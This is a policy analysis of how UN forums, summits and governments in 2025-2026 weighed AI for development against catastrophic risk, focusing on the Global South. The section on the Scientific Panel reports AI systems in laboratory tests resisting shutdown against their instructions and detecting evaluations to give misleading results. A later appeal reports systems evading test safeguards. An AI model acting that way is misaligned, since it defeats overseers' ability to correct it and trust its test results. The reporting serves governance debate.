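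These governments had also missed much of the earlier discussion. The advisory body examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm. It found that 118 countries, including 48 of the 54 in the African group, had joined none of them. Only the G7 members had joined all seven. Many diplomats therefore encountered AI at the UN as a question of who gets access to it, while a smaller group had been discussing its dangers elsewhere.

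Rivalry between the great powers strengthened the developing countries' position. The United States and China each put forward a resolution within four months, and each supported the other's. Developing countries could accept offers from both. Zambia, for example, was among the first sponsors of the American draft, helped lead the talks on the Compact, and co-hosted a meeting with China on AI capacity-building, according to UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*. The timing and contents of the two resolutions are consistent with both powers bidding for votes, though neither has said that it was.

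The Assembly took up both 2024 resolutions under an agenda item on the follow-up to major UN conferences in the economic and social fields. Choosing that item also gave the sponsors good reason to write about the SDGs, whatever their other concerns.

Consensus makes cautious wording more likely, because a single government can threaten to call for a vote. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact* reports critics' complaints that this made the Compact vaguer with each revision. Governments agree more easily on development than on risk. The UN Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) reports that, at a meeting of diplomats in February 2026, governments wanted a "strong development orientation" for the Dialogue and rejected any choice between innovation and safety.

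The wording on development also commits rich countries to very little, since they can support capacity-building on mutually agreed terms without promising any particular sum. A serious commitment on catastrophic risk, by contrast, would probably mean limits on the companies that build the most powerful AI, and most of those companies are in the two countries that sponsored the 2024 resolutions.

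## Has the development framing pushed catastrophic risk off the UN's agenda?

The UN raised catastrophic risk with every government in July 2026. Few of the governments at the first Dialogue that month are recorded as discussing it, and the UN's summary of the results doesn't mention it by name. The tendency to present AI mainly as a matter of SDG progress and fair access explains some of this, but probably not most of it.

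### A warning in the Panel's first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened in Geneva. The Panel begins the executive summary with the benefits, writing that AI, used thoughtfully, can support progress towards the SDGs, advance health science and widen access to education.

The Panel attaches conditions to this promise. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, but the screening saved patients' sight because a care network already existed to treat them. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better while they had it, then underperformed when researchers tested them later. A tutoring system built around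 hints reduced the later underperformance. The Panel also reports that AI support improved outcomes in Kenya, a stronger claim than the randomized trial in Penda Health's clinics justifies.

In the same summary, the Panel warns that AI's abilities are improving faster than the methods for managing its risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". One route is misuse, in which advanced AI gives novices the skills to do harm with computer code, biotechnology or financial markets. Another is loss of human control. The Panel finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking". In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

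Some leading systems can also detect when they are being tested and produce misleading results. This weakens testing, the main tool that developers and governments have, because a good result no longer shows that a system will behave well in use. The Panel adds that developers reportedly use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, which would make it even harder to keep control.

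Laboratory tests of this kind often put a system in a contrived situation, so they show that it can behave badly but not how often it would. The Panel gives no probability of a catastrophe and doesn't explain how a system disobeying instructions in a laboratory could lead to harm on a very large scale. However, its way of working made exaggeration less likely. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs it, told the Dialogue that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, she called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

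The Panel treats development and safety as compatible. Most countries lack the experts to assess the most capable models, and the Panel considers the Global South especially vulnerable to misuse because countries there have less capacity to limit the damage. Urvashi Aneja, who founded the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, called the lack of oversight capacity "one of the least-discussed AI divides", as eTrade for all reported from the Dialogue. Money for AI skills in a poor country could therefore also pay to train people to test dangerous systems.

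Promoting development and limiting catastrophic risk do conflict over open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. These models suit countries that want independence, because sensitive data can stay in the country and no foreign company can cut off access. But users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can neither see the misuse nor stop it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI rates the developer's ability to limit misuse of such models as "almost none".

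### How the UN publicised the warning

UN officials were open about all of this. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel with Ressa, is one of the best-known people to warn of an AI catastrophe. The press release from the United Nations (2026) quotes him before anyone else. He said that as AI becomes more capable, science cannot guarantee that it won't cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". UNRIC, the UN's information office for Western Europe, repeated the warning in a news story, *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

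At the launch, Guterres said that AI could be "the most powerful engine for development", but he also told governments not to wait and warned, "We can no longer say we did not know" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). Later in July, Guterres (2026) told an AI conference in Shanghai that the technology could become one of humanity's "greatest risks".

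The organizers also gave the Panel an hour on the first morning of the Dialogue, before the governments' speeches, and Ressa pointed out that a copy of the report was on every chair. This is strong evidence against a deliberate attempt to keep the subject off the agenda. Governments created the Panel, the UN released its findings in time for the meeting, and its leaders urged everyone to read them. But the publicity didn't commit anyone to anything, and the report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent the views of the UN or of any government.

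Speaking to delegates, the Panel's members described the danger more gently than they had in writing. Bengio said there were "no known technical guarantees" that AI would follow human instructions, norms or laws. He called the present course "seriously dangerous" and said governments and the public needed to wake up. But none of the nine members who presented the report used the word "catastrophic". Among the speakers for the seven working groups, only Balaraman Ravindran of India mentioned loss of control, listing it with bias, deception and flattery by chatbots.

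Ressa illustrated the risks with three cases. Machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, had turned intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. An AI model had found a 27-year-old flaw in one of the world's most secure operating systems, a skill as useful to attackers as to defenders. A 14-year-old boy had died after months of conversation with a chatbot. All three cases matter, but only the software flaw suggests a risk of harm on a very large scale.

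### Guterres's "red lines" and his request for money

Guterres named four priorities at the opening of the first Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence. The UN's official text, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, gives the second as "Second, red lines. Human rights are not negotiable", and the transcript agrees. IISD lists this priority as "red lines", while the UN headline mentions human rights. Guterres added that in justice, health care and policing, machines may inform a decision but people must make it and answer for it.

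"Red lines" already had a broader meaning. In September 2025, Ressa had announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly. Its signatories, including Bengio, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for. Guterres used the same phrase but didn't mention the call, and he set no red line for systems that people might be unable to control.

He came closest to catastrophic risk under his first priority, safety. In one sentence, he called for common baselines for frontier (the most advanced) systems, common ways to verify their risks, and a shared resolve that they meet high standards. He didn't specify there who should set the baselines or by when. The next three paragraphs are about children. They include a pledge that companies could start implementing the next day, with three rules: test any system that a child can reach, allow no sexual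 images of children, and connect a child in distress to human help.

The third priority was capacity, the only one for which Guterres asked governments for resources. More than 20 countries had nominated centres to a UN network for AI training and cooperation, and he was about to propose a Global Fund for AI that would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. He called public money for poor countries' AI capacity "a rounding error" compared with nearly half a trillion dollars of private investment in AI infrastructure in one year. The fourth priority was transparency about the electricity, water and land that AI uses.

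The speech contains no request for money to test frontier systems or prepare for an emergency. The Fund was still only a recommendation in July, so it had provided no new money for either capacity-building or catastrophic risk work. But capacity-building had a named fund, a network and volunteers, while a government that wanted to pay for catastrophic risk work through the UN had nothing comparable to support.

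### Three hours on safe AI

The programme reflected the Dialogue's mandate, which makes development the purpose and safety one of seven subjects. Governments gave their main speeches under the title "Harnessing the benefits of AI for all". The organizers grouped the seven subjects into four themes. According to the United Nations, three were AI's opportunities and implications, the AI divide, and human rights, including human oversight. The other combined safe AI with "interoperability", which means making different countries' rules and tests work together.

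eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* shows that the sessions on safety and on human oversight, where loss of control would most naturally have come up, took place at the same time on the second morning, so a delegation with only one AI expert had to choose between them. Open models came under the theme of AI divides, although the Panel had described how they can make misuse easier.

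United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* provides a transcript of the safety session, which lasted almost three hours. Thirteen governments spoke, including Costa Rica, whose minister co-chaired. None named loss of control over AI systems as a danger. France came closest. It said companies had withdrawn some models because they were too dangerous to put in anyone's hands, and it asked for independent evaluation before release. The United Kingdom's minister, Seema Malhotra, described her country's work on "frontier AI risks" and then its support for AI tools in more than 40 African languages. Brazil said that people must keep final control over decisions, but its examples were jobs, credit, health care and public services.

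Three other speakers did raise the subject. One, the Universal Postal Union, a UN agency, quoted the Panel's finding that nobody can guarantee that autonomous agents will follow instructions. It applied this to parcels, where one automated customs decision affects everyone further along the chain. Another, Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, warned that agents could cause severe harm before a person had time to intervene, and wanted countries to develop red lines together.

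The lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, a separate yearly review by international experts, gave the clearest warning. In a speech of a few minutes, the writer told governments that AI might help people attack with biological weapons, that keeping powerful agents under human control was "an urgent and persistent problem", and that the harm could be catastrophic. No government that spoke afterwards responded to the speech.

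One speaker, Sam Gregory, openly argued for shifting delegates' attention away from catastrophic risk, but toward disinformation rather than development. Gregory directs WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video evidence. He said that people who hear the words "safe, secure, and trustworthy" instinctively think of catastrophic risk, while the most widespread harm was already here, in a world where nobody can tell what is real.

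Several speakers nevertheless supported measures that would help against a catastrophe. An adviser to the United Arab Emirates pointed out that when an AI system fails in one country, nothing ensures that regulators elsewhere learn of it. Costa Rica and Latvia also wanted compatible incident reports, which governments had left out of resolution 79/325. Costa Rica proposed giving AI agents a verifiable identity, limited permissions and a way for people to revoke them. Qinghua Lu, a Panel member from Australia, went furthest, arguing that nobody should deploy a system whose risk exceeds a threshold set by the government.

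Counting uses of the word "catastrophic" would miss all of this. Incident reports and revocable permissions would be useful whether an agent misrouted a parcel or shut down a power grid. But they would not be enough if the system could deceive the people checking it, the problem the Panel described.

### What reached the co-chairs' summary

The Dialogue's planned outcome for 2026 was a summary by the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, rather than an agreed text. Governments don't normally negotiate such summaries line by line; the chairs write their own account. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

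*UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, condenses the summary into four areas of "emerging convergence". First, AI holds promise for sustainable development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity. Second, divides in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. Third, everyone must protect human rights, and children in particular. Fourth, countries need to cooperate because nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN gives them a place to meet.

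The table shows the Panel's main findings alongside these four areas and the lists that the two co-chairs gave at the end of the safety session.

| Panel's finding | Closing lists of the safety session | The four areas in the UN's digest |
|---|---|---|
| AI can advance the SDGs where skills and institutions exist | Outside the session's subject | Taken up |
| A few countries hold most of the computing power, data and skills | Partly taken up, as unequal capacity to make and follow rules | Taken up |
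| AI is harming children | Absent | Taken up |
| AI makes it harder to agree on what is true | Taken up | Absent |
| Developers largely test their own models | Taken up, as a call for independent testing | Absent |
| Abilities are outrunning risk management, which may lead to catastrophe | Softened to a need for rules that adapt to more autonomous AI | Softened to "risks" |
| Nobody has reliable methods to control highly autonomous systems | Softened to a need for human oversight | Absent |

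The last column shows what a UN office thought most worth repeating, since a digest can omit parts of the co-chairs' full summary. CADE picks out much the same themes. The closing lists are better evidence about the session because the co-chairs gave them in full. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, offered five lessons, and Costa Rica's minister offered ten. Finlay had opened the session by calling for precautionary action on "the most severe risks", but catastrophe and loss of control appear in neither list.

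Catastrophic risk was sidelined, since experts raised it in writing and in person, yet it received only a minor place in the results. But the four areas also omit disinformation, one of the three warnings in Guterres's speech, and AI's use of electricity and water, even though the latter was one of his four priorities and bears directly on the SDGs. Whoever condensed the summary kept broad themes that few governments would dispute and lost several kinds of inconvenient detail in the process.

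### The ITU's dialogue a year earlier

The ITU's own AI Governance Dialogue, held during the AI for Good summit on 10 July 2025, went similarly. Brian Tse of Concordia AI opened its session on advanced AI by listing four dangers of frontier systems: misuse, accidents, loss of control, and wider damage to society such as lost jobs. According to Digital Watch's *From principles to practice* (2025), the session lasted half an hour and its format was "AI governance speed dating". Loss of control was on the agenda, but delegates can hardly have examined it closely.

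The *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) summed up the day under the heading of "inclusive, trusted, and innovative" governance. The co-chairs came from the United Arab Emirates' telecommunications regulator and the French government. Their "Ten Pillars" then became the ITU's suggested contribution to the UN Dialogue. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) introduces the pillars by quoting the agency's deputy head, Tomas Lamanauskas, on a "huge hunger" for inclusive governance, which he says begins with access to skills and infrastructure.

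In both years, the people who brought up loss of control were AI safety specialists, and the organizers introduced the results in terms of inclusion. The two meetings were in the same city and the ITU was involved in both, so they are not independent cases, and the repetition adds only a little to the evidence. The ITU didn't hide safety in 2026 either, since it put "AI safety, accountability and human oversight" at the top of its announcement of the Dialogue (ITU, 2026).

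### Why governments said so little

Australia, Brazil, France, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom all spoke in the 2026 safety session, but none raised the risk of catastrophic harm from advanced AI. They already knew about this risk, because all six had signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which warned of it.

They may have thought the subject belonged elsewhere. Malhotra pointed to the network of national AI safety institutes and to the International AI Safety Report, for which Britain provides the secretariat. Australia asked the Dialogue to build on existing work, including the series of AI summits, one of which was held in Delhi in February 2026. The Safety Report's lead writer described a division of labour in which the UN's Panel takes a broad view and the Safety Report examines frontier risks in depth. This arrangement is sensible for countries that take part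 in both. But if the UN leaves catastrophic risk to other bodies, the 118 countries that take no part in such discussions may not discuss it anywhere.

Other venues don't always take up catastrophic risk either. The G7, a group of rich democracies, had no duty to organize its 2026 summit in Evian, France, around the SDGs. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the AI talks there concentrated on child safety, supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure. Child safety was thus a top priority at the G7 as well as at the UN, which suggests that something other than the development framing contributed to its prominence.

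Part of the reason may be that governments respond more to evidence of harm that has already happened. The Panel could report that people had turned images of an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexual deepfakes, and Ressa could describe a boy whose mother had testified before the US Congress. For loss of control, the Panel had laboratory results and no guarantees. A minister can easily explain a child safety law to voters, but it is harder to justify preparing for an event that has never happened and that foreign companies would cause, even if the possible harm is far greater.

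Poorer countries' own priorities also play a part, since their governments didn't need a UN agency to persuade them that access to AI matters. The head of the World Meteorological Organization told the session that when it asked national weather services about AI, their main concern was equitable access. Libya's president, Mohamed Menfi, told the opening plenary that Africa had fewer than 2 per cent of the world's data centres. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement from an organization of developing countries, called for commitments backed by finance. Pakistan addressed safety directly but asked who defines it and in whose interest, since a few states and companies set most of the tests.

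Opposition from the United States and from companies is a plausible explanation, but it has less direct evidence. American and Chinese sites hold about 90 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and neither government spoke in the safety session. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, responded to people who questioned whether the UN was acting within its mandate. That autumn the United States proposed keeping the ITU out of AI governance, which shows that such resistance existed. Companies in the session asked for compatible rules rather than none. The Indian software firm Infosys complained of the burden of following many different rules, and the accountancy firm EY argued that good governance means making sure that AI works as intended.

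Such resistance could explain why nobody negotiated limits on frontier systems. It explains less well why governments didn't mention the danger, since a sentence in a speech or a chairs' summary isn't binding. In the opening plenary, Georgia's president, Mikheil Kavelashvili, called for "effectively preventing existential risks" and then spoke of AI as a partner in ending poverty and curing disease. His example shows that a head of state could raise both subjects in one speech.

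### What the development framing did

The development framing had its clearest effect before delegates arrived, through the 2025 mandate and the programme the organizers built on it. In the safety session, catastrophic risk competed for attention mainly with the question of how to make rules compatible, rather than with development. The moderator of the first panel asked about frameworks, fragmentation and technical standards, so most answers were about compatibility, and a delegate who came to talk about losing control of AI would have had to change the subject.

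The framing also affects what people mean by "risk". Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the Dialogue as a meeting about "the risks emerging from the widening technological gap". This fairly describes much of what governments said, and the gap does carry risks, including dependence on systems that a country can't inspect. But if being left behind is the main danger, faster adoption looks like the remedy, and without better oversight it would worsen some of the other dangers the Panel identified.

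The evidence so far can't separate this effect from governments' existing priorities, because both would produce the same speeches. Drafts would be better evidence, and the next session should provide some. It will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The new co-chairs, from South Korea and from Saint Kitts and Nevis, have to consult governments on "common understandings", and they will have the Panel's next annual report. If an early draft mentions the lack of reliable methods for controlling autonomous systems and a later one doesn't, the most direct evidence yet would be which delegations asked for the cut and the reasons they gave.

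## Do governments in the Global South regard catastrophic risk as someone else's problem?

Some do, but fewer than their silence at the first UN Dialogue suggests. The presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed an appeal for control of the most advanced AI models in September 2026, and Barbados co-hosted a UN summit on AI safety two months later. Barbados is a high-income country, but it negotiates alongside developing countries at the UN. The appeal and the summit both addressed fairer access to AI as well as safety.

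### Reasons to leave it to others

Present needs are the most obvious reason. A health minister can estimate how many children a vaccination campaign will save, but nobody can estimate how much a plan for an AI catastrophe would reduce the danger. Access to AI also appeals because people can see the benefits. In September 2026 Sebastian Bastian, the innovation minister of the Bahamas, asked for small island states to take part from the start in global work on AI and disaster resilience. He warned that access would mean little without the capacity to use and sustain the technology, according to The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026).

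This explains how governments spend money better than it explains what they leave out of their speeches.

Some citizens also put local concerns first. In *Do they really think Skynet is coming?* (2026), a Barbados Today column about the Bridgetown summit, Robert Chase asked whether people should worry about a future like the one in the Terminator films and answered "Maybe". He wrote that he pays attention when developers say their systems need safeguards, but that his own thoughts were "closer to home". His column shows that a person can take the danger seriously and still care more about something else, though one columnist doesn't represent public opinion in Barbados, let alone in the whole Global South.

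Another reason is that responsibility for the risk lies elsewhere. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the systems that people fear, and only they and their home governments can easily halt a training run. If Zambia's government assigned its few AI experts to the problem, it would be paying to manage a danger from which others profit. The polluter-pays principle suggests that the companies and their governments should bear the cost. Other countries still have reason to speak up, because the harm could reach them too.

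Developing countries also have reason to fear that rich ones will use safety to justify withholding technology. In January 2025 the US government, citing national security, issued a rule that would have let 18 close partners buy advanced AI chips freely while limiting sales to most other countries. The next administration withdrew it that May. Chatham House says that countries that depend on foreign AI face a difficult choice between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. Strict limits on open-weight models could remove the second option and leave these countries with no say over the price or terms of the American systems.

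### Why distance gives little protection

Poorer countries would suffer from a catastrophe they had done nothing to cause. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, said before the Bridgetown summit that developers may build models in a couple of places, but "the risk can travel anywhere". According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), he cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. The World Bank classes about 25 countries as low-income, so most of them have no team of their own.

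The lack of money that makes catastrophe seem a remote concern would also make recovery harder. If an AI-assisted attack started a pandemic, countries without vaccine factories would probably wait longest for doses, as they did with COVID-19. Governments that already spend heavily on debt would have little left for rebuilding.

These governments also have votes at the UN. Through the Group of 77, they can influence what the UN discusses and what it asks of its experts, though they can't order an American company to stop training a model. When governments review the Global Digital Compact, for example, the Group could press to restore the early warnings that negotiators dropped from the Panel's mandate in 2025.

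### The bystanders' influence

Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could have more influence over catastrophic risk than most people assume. All three authors belonged to the ILINA Program, an AI safety research programme in Kenya. They attribute the neglect of such countries partly to the field of AI governance, which had concentrated on the United States, China and Europe. For example, they cite a recruitment notice in which Open Philanthropy, then by far the field's leading funder, preferred policy candidates who specialized in the United States, the European Union, Britain or China. A government that treated catastrophic risk as someone else's problem therefore held a view that many experts shared.

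Abungu and colleagues write about AI that can outperform the best humans at high-level tasks, make and carry out plans in the real world, and understand its strategic position. They give three technical reasons why countries in the Global South could affect whether such AI escapes human control.

AI training needs enormous computing power, so a government gains influence if a suitable supercomputer or data centre stands on its territory. India had built 18 supercomputers under a national programme, and four of them were on the 2023 list of the world's 500 fastest. Developers also improve chatbots by having people rate their answers, and a country where many of these people work could regulate what they do. Open models also matter because a developer anywhere could adapt them into something more dangerous.

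These reasons all depend on how companies build AI, and they differ in strength. India's supercomputers were an achievement, but the largest AI clusters are now overwhelmingly American and Chinese. Few governments elsewhere could stop a frontier project by closing a data centre, although they could refuse to host one. The argument about open models seems stronger today because many countries use them to gain independence. Abungu and colleagues quote a warning by Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman that AI governance is only as good as the worst-governed country, company or technology. A lax government could undermine everyone else's rules, though even a strict one would struggle to monitor everyone who downloads an open model.

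The paper's fourth reason is political. Developing countries have helped shape international rules before, and the narratives they adopt can affect the outcome. Abungu and colleagues give two examples. In climate talks, developing countries argued that moving away from carbon would hinder economic growth. In patent talks, they argued that public health mattered more than intellectual property, which helped produce a 2001 World Trade Organization declaration affirming that governments may license cheap copies of patented medicines.

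Abungu and colleagues then ask what would happen if governments in the Global South adopted the narrative that highly capable AI will be crucial for their development. That narrative is close to the ITU's vision, and it would make any limit on AI matter more to these governments. They would see a pause in training more capable systems as a way to keep their countries poor, because they would expect to need those systems to escape poverty.

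The premise is doubtful, at least for the uses that development agencies usually promote. The clinics in Nairobi and the after-school lessons in Nigeria didn't need anything like the AI that Abungu and colleagues fear. So a government can want today's tools in every clinic and limits on systems that nobody knows how to control. The two aims aren't completely separate, because competition to build the most advanced models also helps make older ones cheaper.

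### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The balance between safety and access has changed over a series of summits outside the UN. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The 28 countries that signed its declaration included Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The declaration warned of catastrophic harm, but it also addressed development from the start. It opened with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and said that AI should be safe "for the good of all" (Digital Watch, *The Bletchley declaration on AI safety*). It also supported "development-oriented approaches" that could help developing countries build AI capacity (Resilience Intel, 2023).

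At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leaders made innovation and inclusivity priorities alongside safety, but a smaller group took on the detailed work on safety. Ten countries and the European Union issued the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), and none of the ten was a lower- or middle-income country. Kenya joined the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which grew out of the summit, but it was the only lower- or middle-income country among the ten members that GZERO Media listed before the network's first meeting that November. Most governments in the Global South were not involved in working out how to test dangerous models, so it is unsurprising that they did not regard the task as theirs.

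The change in emphasis was clear by the Paris summit of February 2025, which drew participants from more than 100 countries. The summit statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) presents its priorities as ways to serve the public interest and "bridge digital divides" by speeding up progress on the SDGs. Although the UN did not organize the summit, the statement uses the language of AI for Good.

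India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in a developing country. Free Malaysia Today (2026) reports that the declaration called secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust and maximising societal and economic benefits". Safety appears here mainly as a condition for getting people to use and benefit from AI. Much of the discussion was about drug discovery, translation, job losses, online abuse and data centres' electricity use.

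Rich countries did at least as much as poor ones to bring about this change. Anne Bouverot, the French envoy who prepared the Paris summit, wanted to do everything possible to reduce the risks and to help AI develop towards "positive outcomes". French Tech Journal's *Global AI Summit Aims to Bridge Digital Divide and Promote 'AI Biodiversity'* lists bridging the digital divide among the summit's main aims. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the Paris statement, though the United States did sign in New Delhi.

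India called its meeting an "impact" summit, and many developing countries had reasons to welcome the change. But France had already widened the agenda, and the United States had openly lost interest in the old one. The growing number of participants probably mattered too, since a meeting of 100 countries will spend more time on access than a meeting of 28.

The early focus on safety hadn't produced firm commitments. Analysts quoted before the New Delhi summit doubted that it would bring strong pledges, partly because governments had made only vague promises in Britain, South Korea and France. The earlier summits never agreed on binding limits on frontier AI, so development language can't have displaced them.

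### An appeal for control

Seven months after New Delhi, a joint appeal led by Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, returned to safety while also mentioning access. The appeal, published on 21 September as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), warns that capable AI systems have recently evaded test safeguards and broken into real-world systems, and that development could outpace the ability to manage risks.

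The signatories want companies to test models before release and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents. Most ambitiously, they ask UN members to consider a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability. Such an institution would resemble the stronger one that the UN's advisory body had said might become necessary, and would go much further than anything the General Assembly has agreed to.

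The appeal also calls on leaders to act "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits, and to give every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. These requests may have made it easier for some governments to sign, though there is no evidence that any made access a condition of signing.

Leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries signed the appeal at first, along with the president of the European Commission. Among them were President William Ruto of Kenya, President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan. Singapore, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, which are rich but belong to the Group of 77, also signed. India was not on the first list, and neither was Brazil or any other country in Latin America or the Caribbean. By 20 November, according to Global Issues, 32 states supported the appeal,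 still only a sixth of the UN's members.

Kenya's record shows why it is hard to sort governments into those that care about catastrophe and those that don't. Kenya signed the Bletchley Declaration and joined the network of safety institutes, but its 2025 AI strategy cites the declaration without its warning of catastrophic harm. A year later, Kenya's president signed an appeal for control of frontier models. Different officials may have handled each document. The documents also have different purposes, since a national strategy is mainly a plan for what the government itself can do and an appeal is a call for others to act.

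### What Guterres and Mottley asked for

The UN and Barbados held the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Guterres and the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, hosted it. Nationnews' *Barbados to host international AI safety summit* (2026) had reported the plan about three weeks earlier. The UN expected about 150 people, in person or online, including ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat, Chinese experts and heads of AI safety institutes. More than 250 took part, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The organizers excluded military uses of AI, as the UN texts do, and devoted one roundtable to access, inclusion and languages.

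Guterres asked governments to begin talks on a shared framework for managing AI risks. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a republished UN News story, lists six elements: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support so that every country can apply the rest. Gill had explained beforehand that countries could use the framework to build their own AI safety systems, and that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation.

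Guterres told reporters that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". Taken literally, that would mean slowing some companies down, since the Panel had already warned that AI's abilities were advancing faster than risk management. None of the six elements gives anyone the power to do this. Independent oversight could lead to that power, but only if governments decided what happens when a model fails a test.

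Guterres also said that 111 of the countries at the July Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. He presumably meant organized initiatives such as the summits, because every UN member could take part in the General Assembly's resolutions on AI. Even so, the figure suggests that many governments are only now forming their views.

Mottley approached safety as a customer of AI companies. She agreed that a frontier developer should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. She wanted the kill switch to be a condition of sale.

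These requests would turn a vague worry about distant laboratories into terms a government could put in a contract. Enforcing those terms would be harder than writing them. A Barbadian court could order an American company to pay, but might not be able to collect unless the company had assets in Barbados. A shutdown switch could stop a faulty service that local banks and hospitals used. It wouldn't stop someone abroad from using an AI agent to attack them, and it couldn't recall an open-weight model people had already downloaded. A country whose hospitals relied on the service would also hesitate to turn it off.

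Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company could decline its terms. A group of countries that bought AI together would be harder to refuse. In a video message, President Macron suggested that larger markets use their buying power in a similar way, by making acceptance of the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security a condition for selling AI. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. If the European Union adopted such a rule, companies might apply the same protections elsewhere to avoid making separate versions.

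Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the summit that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety", but that it needed to spread faster, especially in the Global South. The two claims are compatible, because spreading existing tools is different from developing more powerful ones. Microsoft sells cloud services and AI around the world, so it has a commercial interest in that spread.

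Mottley rejected the idea that countries must choose between safety and inclusion. According to Xinhua's Chinese report, she said that a country unable to understand and regulate AI systems could not protect its people. This is probably the best answer to the view that poor countries need access first and safety later, because a ministry that buys an AI system it cannot test also takes on a new danger.

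### Money and dates

The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Although the document's title refers to safety, its main request, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), is for more investment in AI capacity in the Global South. Mottley said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Other proposals included stronger institutions for managing AI risks and shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI.

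| Request at Bridgetown | Who should act or pay | Sum reported | Deadline reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for managing AI risks | UN member states | None | Within a year |
| Human control of frontier models | An international initiative | None | None |
| Regional pools of GPUs | Governments, businesses and philanthropies | None | None |
| More investment in AI capacity | Governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations | None | None |
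| Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building | Not specified | None | None |

The only deadline came from Guterres, and reports of it differ. Xinhua reports that he urged governments to develop the framework within a year, while allAfrica reports only that he asked them to begin discussions. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. The organizers never planned a negotiated outcome, and nothing that happened in Bridgetown obliges any government to act.

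Finland saw the result as support for its appeal. Its transport and communications minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the call for control, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Her ministry said the main message was that AI development should be human-centred and well governed, with more attention to sharing the benefits evenly. That description does not make clear that fear of losing control over AI was one reason for the meeting.

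In July the South Centre had asked for "measurable progress" as well as finance. Bridgetown doesn't yet meet that standard for either half of its agenda. The South Centre's summary of its position is about using AI for development and doesn't mention severe risks, but the same standard would work just as well for a promise to test frontier models.

### Could the two be part of one bargain?

Development and safety compete for attention at international meetings, where a minister has a few minutes to speak and a small delegation can't attend two sessions at once. They also conflict over open-weight models, since limiting these would take a useful option away from poor countries. They compete much less for money, because incident response teams, trained evaluators and tests in local languages would all help a country both use AI and protect itself from it. For example, a team that tested a health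 chatbot in a Caribbean creole could also check whether the model would help someone plan an attack.

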